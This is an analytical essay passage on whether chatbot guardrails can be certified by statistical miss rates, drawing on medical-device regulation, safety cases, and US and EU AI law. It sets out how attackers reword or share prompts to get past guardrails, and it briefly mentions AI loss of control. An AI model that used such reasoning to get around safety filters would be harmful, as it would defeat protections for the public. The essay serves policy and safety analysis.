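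The developer can also check the guardrail directly by sending newly written harmful prompts through the live system every week. If the guardrail's catch rate fell from 99% to 95%, it would miss about 15 prompts in a batch of 300 instead of three. This check would reveal a fault in the guardrail, but not a change in what users ask.

### From an error rate to a safety case

A certified error rate does not settle whether ten misses a day are acceptable. Some developers and researchers propose to decide that with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from the claim that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold, then breaks that claim into smaller, testable ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*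 (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not give serious help in causing harm even without safeguards. If the model could, the developer needs a control case, an argument that the safeguards are enough.

The guardrail's miss rate would be one of the smaller claims in a control case. Suppose the guardrail misses 17 harmful prompts a day, the figure at the confidence bound. If the chatbot itself refuses 90% of those, and 1 in 100 of the remaining answers gives serious help, about six people a year get such help. If the chatbot refuses only half, the number is about 31. The developer must measure the refusal rate on prompts that the guardrail missed, because the two safeguards may fail on the same prompts.

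The example safety case also assumes that the developer can notice a growing risk and respond within a month, a period it describes as an arbitrary stand-in. The sampled review above could not support that assumption, because it finds only about two misses a month. If the true number doubled, it would find about four, and an increase that small could easily be chance. To detect a doubling within a month, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 of the near-threshold prompts every day, enough for the monthly count to rise from about 20 to about 40.

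## Which conditions of the medical precedent do guardrails fail to meet?

A guardrail's measured catch rate is useful only if future harmful prompts resemble the ones in the test. Some chatbot users undermine this assumption by searching for wording that gets past the guardrail. The equivalent assumption holds fairly well for medical tests, because people with diabetes don't look for retinal photographs that will fool IDx-DR.

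The comparison with other industries gave six conditions for accepting statistical evidence: inputs like those tested, limited harm from each failure, observable outcomes, a fallback, a stable version and someone accountable. Guardrails usually have a good fallback, but they have trouble meeting the other five conditions.

### Users who look for the failure

Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of harmful prompts and an attacker keeps rewording one request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within 299. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of getting past a guardrail with a miss rate of *p*. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which a program could make in an afternoon.

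Real attempts to get past a guardrail are not independent. The guardrail may block some requests in almost any wording, but attackers can learn from each refusal. Filters that score well on fixed tests generally do worse against attackers who adapt to the filter.

An attacker can also share a wording that works. The guardrail in the worked example misses 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts a day. If 200 of the 1,000 start to use a shared wording that always passes, it will miss 208, and its catch rate will fall from 99% to 79% without any change to the guardrail. The certified rate mostly measures how well the guardrail stops people who don't try very hard to get past it. That is useful to know, because stopping casual misuse prevents some harm, but it is a poor guide to the worst case.

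According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA doubts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative AI, even when there are no attackers. A maker can collect conversations and gradually learn what patients ask, but attackers change their requests in response to what the maker has learned.

The cybersecurity rules in medical device law are a closer precedent for guardrails. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale in new submissions. Nobody asks pacemaker makers to report what percentage of hacking attempts their devices block. Guardrail developers can borrow several methods from security engineers.

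Guardrail testers can measure how much work a successful attack takes, instead of how many prompts get through. If skilled testers spend 1,500 hours without a successful attack, and each hour is equally likely to produce one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success per 500 hours, with 95% confidence. But at that upper bound, a hundred equally skilled attackers who spend five hours each would together succeed once on average. The estimate would also be less reassuring if AI agents made an hour of attack much cheaper.

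Developers can also respond quickly. If 200 prompts a day use the shared wording, about 6,000 get through in a month, but only 200 do if the developer blocks the wording after one day. Speed helps most against attacks that become popular, but someone who wants to build a weapon has a good reason to keep a working prompt secret.

Limiting access makes repeated attempts harder. If a developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker with a 1% chance per attempt needs about 14 accounts for even odds of success. Opening that many is difficult if every account requires proof of identity. But the guardrail also blocks 0.5% of benign prompts, so an honest user who sends 20 prompts a day would be blocked five times in about 50 days. The developer would have to review accounts before closing them, or count only blocks that come close together.

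A developer can also release the whole model to fewer people. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The developer then knows who the users are, as in a clinical trial, but everyone else has to wait for access.

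### How much harm one miss can do

When IDx-DR misses a case of retinopathy, it harms one patient, usually slowly. An answer that helped someone make a weapon could harm thousands of people, and the developer could not take it back.

An average is a good guide to total harm when failures are frequent and each does a little damage, but not when one rare event accounts for nearly all the harm. The earlier estimate was that about six people a year would get serious help despite the safeguards. Suppose 1 in 10,000 such people goes on to kill 100,000 others. The expected toll is 60 deaths a year, but such an attack would happen about once in 1,700 years. If the proportion were 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be 600 deaths a year, and ten years of monitoring would still very probably show no attack. No trial can measure that proportion, so any estimate of the harm depends on a guess.

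The case for certifying a guardrail by its error rate therefore depends on what it guards against.

| Guardrail against | Likely harm from one miss | Users it must stop | Is a measured error rate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic requests | Wasted time or embarrassment | Mostly ordinary customers | Yes |
| Offensive output | Distress to one or a few readers | Ordinary users and some pranksters | Usually, with results by language and group |
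| Dangerous medical advice | Injury or death of one person | Mostly people who want correct advice | Sometimes, with strict limits on the worst errors |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Possibly thousands of deaths | Determined attackers | No, it is one part of a larger argument |

The FDA's methods fit the medical guardrail best because its users are patients and a miss usually harms a single patient. A certifier could copy the glucose monitor rule, which sets a confidence bound for ordinary errors and separate limits for errors that could kill.

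Defenders of statistical assurance can reply that even a serious miss rarely leads to catastrophe, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill. This is a good argument today, but it gets weaker as models become able to make up for an attacker's lack of skill.

Even a good guardrail leaves some risk that a developer could avoid by not releasing the model. The model's benefits have to justify that risk, as the benefits of a medical device have to outweigh its risks. Another reply is that a model is safer with a guardrail than without one, just as regulators can accept driverless cars because human drivers crash more often. That comparison leaves out the option of not releasing the model.

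In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares today's most capable models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thinks later systems may be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules. If he is right, a scheme based on product certification may be suitable for only a short time.

### Misuse out of sight

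When a guardrail misses a harmful prompt, any harm from the answer may come months later, and investigators may never connect it with the conversation. Clinics have a milder form of this problem when IDx-DR wrongly clears a patient, but the patient has no reason to hide the disease.

Developers have one advantage over clinics, because they can keep conversations and search them again. In the worked example, a month's traffic contains about 300 missed prompts among 300 million. Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads everything, finds half the misses and wrongly flags 1 benign prompt in 10,000. Reviewers would receive about 150 real misses mixed with 30,000 false flags, and at 1,000 a day they could read them all in a month. When reviewers sampled prompts near the threshold instead, they found only about two misses for the same amount of reading.

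This search requires logs, so a developer can't do it if it has promised business customers not to store their prompts, or if people download and run its model themselves. The second model may also miss what the guardrail missed, so finding few misses would be weak evidence that few occurred.

### New models and identical copies

A certificate for a guardrail has to name the model it protects, because how much a miss matters depends on that model. The estimate of six people a year assumed that 1 in 100 of the answers that got past both safeguards gave serious help. If the developer installs a more capable model and that share rises to 1 in 20, the estimate rises to about 31 with the same guardrail.

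AI models often last only 10 to 15 months before they are replaced, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-release approval. A review that lasted about a year, as the typical De Novo review does, could take up most of a model's life.

A change plan would reduce the delay, because a developer can automate much of a guardrail's test and repeat it for each new model within days. Judging how much the new model's answers would help an attacker is harder to automate and requires experts in weapons or computer security.

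Copies of the same guardrail also share every weakness. Copies of IDx-DR are identical too, but patients don't share ways to fool it. If a hundred companies use the same guardrail, a wording that gets past it at one company may work at all the others on the same day. Buying the guardrail from a large supplier with a good record doesn't protect a company from this.

However, identical copies are easier to repair, because a supplier that runs the guardrail on its own servers can correct them all at once. By contrast, most of the AI device recalls that Lee and colleagues studied were still open when the study ended. The advantage disappears when companies download the guardrail, because each must then install the correction itself.

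### Refusal as a fallback

A chatbot can refuse at almost any moment, and the user is usually no worse off than before asking. Few other safety-critical systems can reach a safe state so easily. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a driverless car needs somewhere safe to pull over.

Refusal is dangerous when someone needs urgent help. A parent who asks how many tablets would poison a small child may have just found an empty bottle. Because this prompt resembles a harmful one, a guardrail may block it much more often than the average benign prompt. Suppose 1 in 10,000 benign prompts in the worked example comes from a person in an emergency, or about 1,000 a day. If the guardrail blocks 10% of these, it would refuse about 100 people in an emergency each day.

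The developer can make the refusal useful. A fixed message with the numbers for emergency services and poison control has an exact specification, so a programmer can verify that it appears after every block. The message gives the parent someone to call, though it doesn't replace a good answer.

AI agents that carry out tasks are harder to stop safely. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may do more damage than one that finishes. The developer has to design a safe stopping point for each kind of task, much as a drone's designer does.

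### Who answers for a miss

The FDA can inspect the maker of any authorised medical device, order it to recall the device, and seek a court order against it. The FDA also receives reports when a device may have caused serious harm. No US federal statute gives an agency the same set of powers over general-purpose chatbots.

The closest federal arrangement is an accord on AI safety that President Trump and several companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It is voluntary, though its backers call it "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

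In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

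Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start before the minimum standards are due, which are internal to each company. An auditor who finds that a guardrail misses 5% of harmful prompts can report the figure, but can't call it a breach unless someone has set a maximum miss rate below 5%.

The auditors might not examine guardrails against misuse. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls concern what models do by themselves more than what they help users do.

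State laws are binding. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to enact a broad law on the most capable models, and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits do not begin until 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that auditors will examine a model's risks and the measures against them, and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must explain each way the developer departed from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

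Incident reports are due sooner than the 30 days device makers usually have. Illinois allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the accounting firm KPMG. But the duty to report covers fewer kinds of failure. In Illinois, critical safety incidents include certain thefts of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Device makers must report some malfunctions that have hurt nobody, but a guardrail that let through a dangerous request would not obviously count as an incident if nobody had yet come to harm.

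Congress may suspend these state laws. A draft bill from June 2026 would block states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so much state law.

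The European Union has powers closer to the FDA's. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act also lets the European Commission fine the developer and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the developer does not need approval before release, and the Act sets no numerical limit on how often a guardrail may fail.

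### A guardrail judged without a published standard

The US government has already taken one guarded model off the market. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them.

According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), another company had claimed to have found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government justified the controls with verbal evidence rather than a report from an expert evaluation. Fable returned weeks later with guardrails that switch to weaker models more often. Officials had in effect found one set of guardrails inadequate and another acceptable, but nobody outside the talks knows what test either had to pass.

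*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a licensing system in practice. That may overstate how settled it is, but after what happened to Fable, developers have good reason to treat a government request as an order. Guardrail makers have no published bounds to aim for, unlike makers of glucose monitors, who can read the required bounds before designing the sensor.

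### The debate over an FDA for AI

The idea of an approval body for AI briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order under which models would be released once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The FDA requires makers to show that a drug is safe, but it judges safety by weighing benefits against risks. Later that month Trump postponed signing an order that critics had compared to the FDA, saying he disliked parts of it (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

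Supporters of approval argue that it makes companies produce evidence they would not otherwise collect. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that much of the drug industry was opaque until the FDA required firms to pay for research and document it. This argument applies well to guardrails, since few developers publish both a miss rate and a rate of wrong blocks. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval for frontier models, but says governments should take several preparatory steps first.

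Amodei prefers the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. He proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. His company would have to pass the tests, which makes his support notable, but large developers can also afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

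In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell find several problems with applying approval regulation to frontier AI, including the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about its harms, and the number of different parties who build and adapt it. They don't rule out approval, and they expect better testing methods and experience with other rules to help. A guardrail with a stated policy and a named model is easier to define than a general-purpose model, so the difficulty of defining the product is less of a problem for it.

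Delay is a more practical objection. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that models have countless safe and valuable uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities and flagging rare diseases, and that people lose all of them while an agency reviews the dangerous few. That loss is real, but its size depends on what the agency reviews. People lose far more when an agency holds back a whole model for a year than when it spends two weeks testing the model's weapons guardrail.

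Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, fears that an approval body would favour established companies and punish those out of political favour. Even supporters of regulation see some of these faults in the FDA. A report by the AI Now Institute (2024) criticises the movement of staff between the agency and industry, the agency's dependence on company fees, and the effect of its rules on competition. Londoño still considers the FDA's process better than the one Fable went through, because a statutory agency has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Although they disagree about an approval body, the Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the current arrangement with a law that limits what officials can do.

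The FDA's device rules might still be the wrong FDA rules to copy. Kim (2026), a legal scholar, argues that device regulation doesn't suit even medical AI, because it rests on a theory of equivalence that is incompatible with how machine learning works. An AI agency that used the 510(k) route would clear each guardrail by comparing it with an earlier one, even though attackers might already know how to beat both. Kim's objection applies less to fixed numerical bounds and fresh tests, which don't depend on comparison with an earlier product.

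An agency could also take on a narrower job than approving models. It could keep a private set of test prompts, set acceptance criteria for guardrails against the gravest harms, collect incident reports from all developers and suspend any guardrail that fails. The government already has some of the expertise, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to Fortune. Congress would still have to give the agency power to act on a bad result, and someone would have to decide how many harmless requests a guardrail may block to stop one more harmful request.
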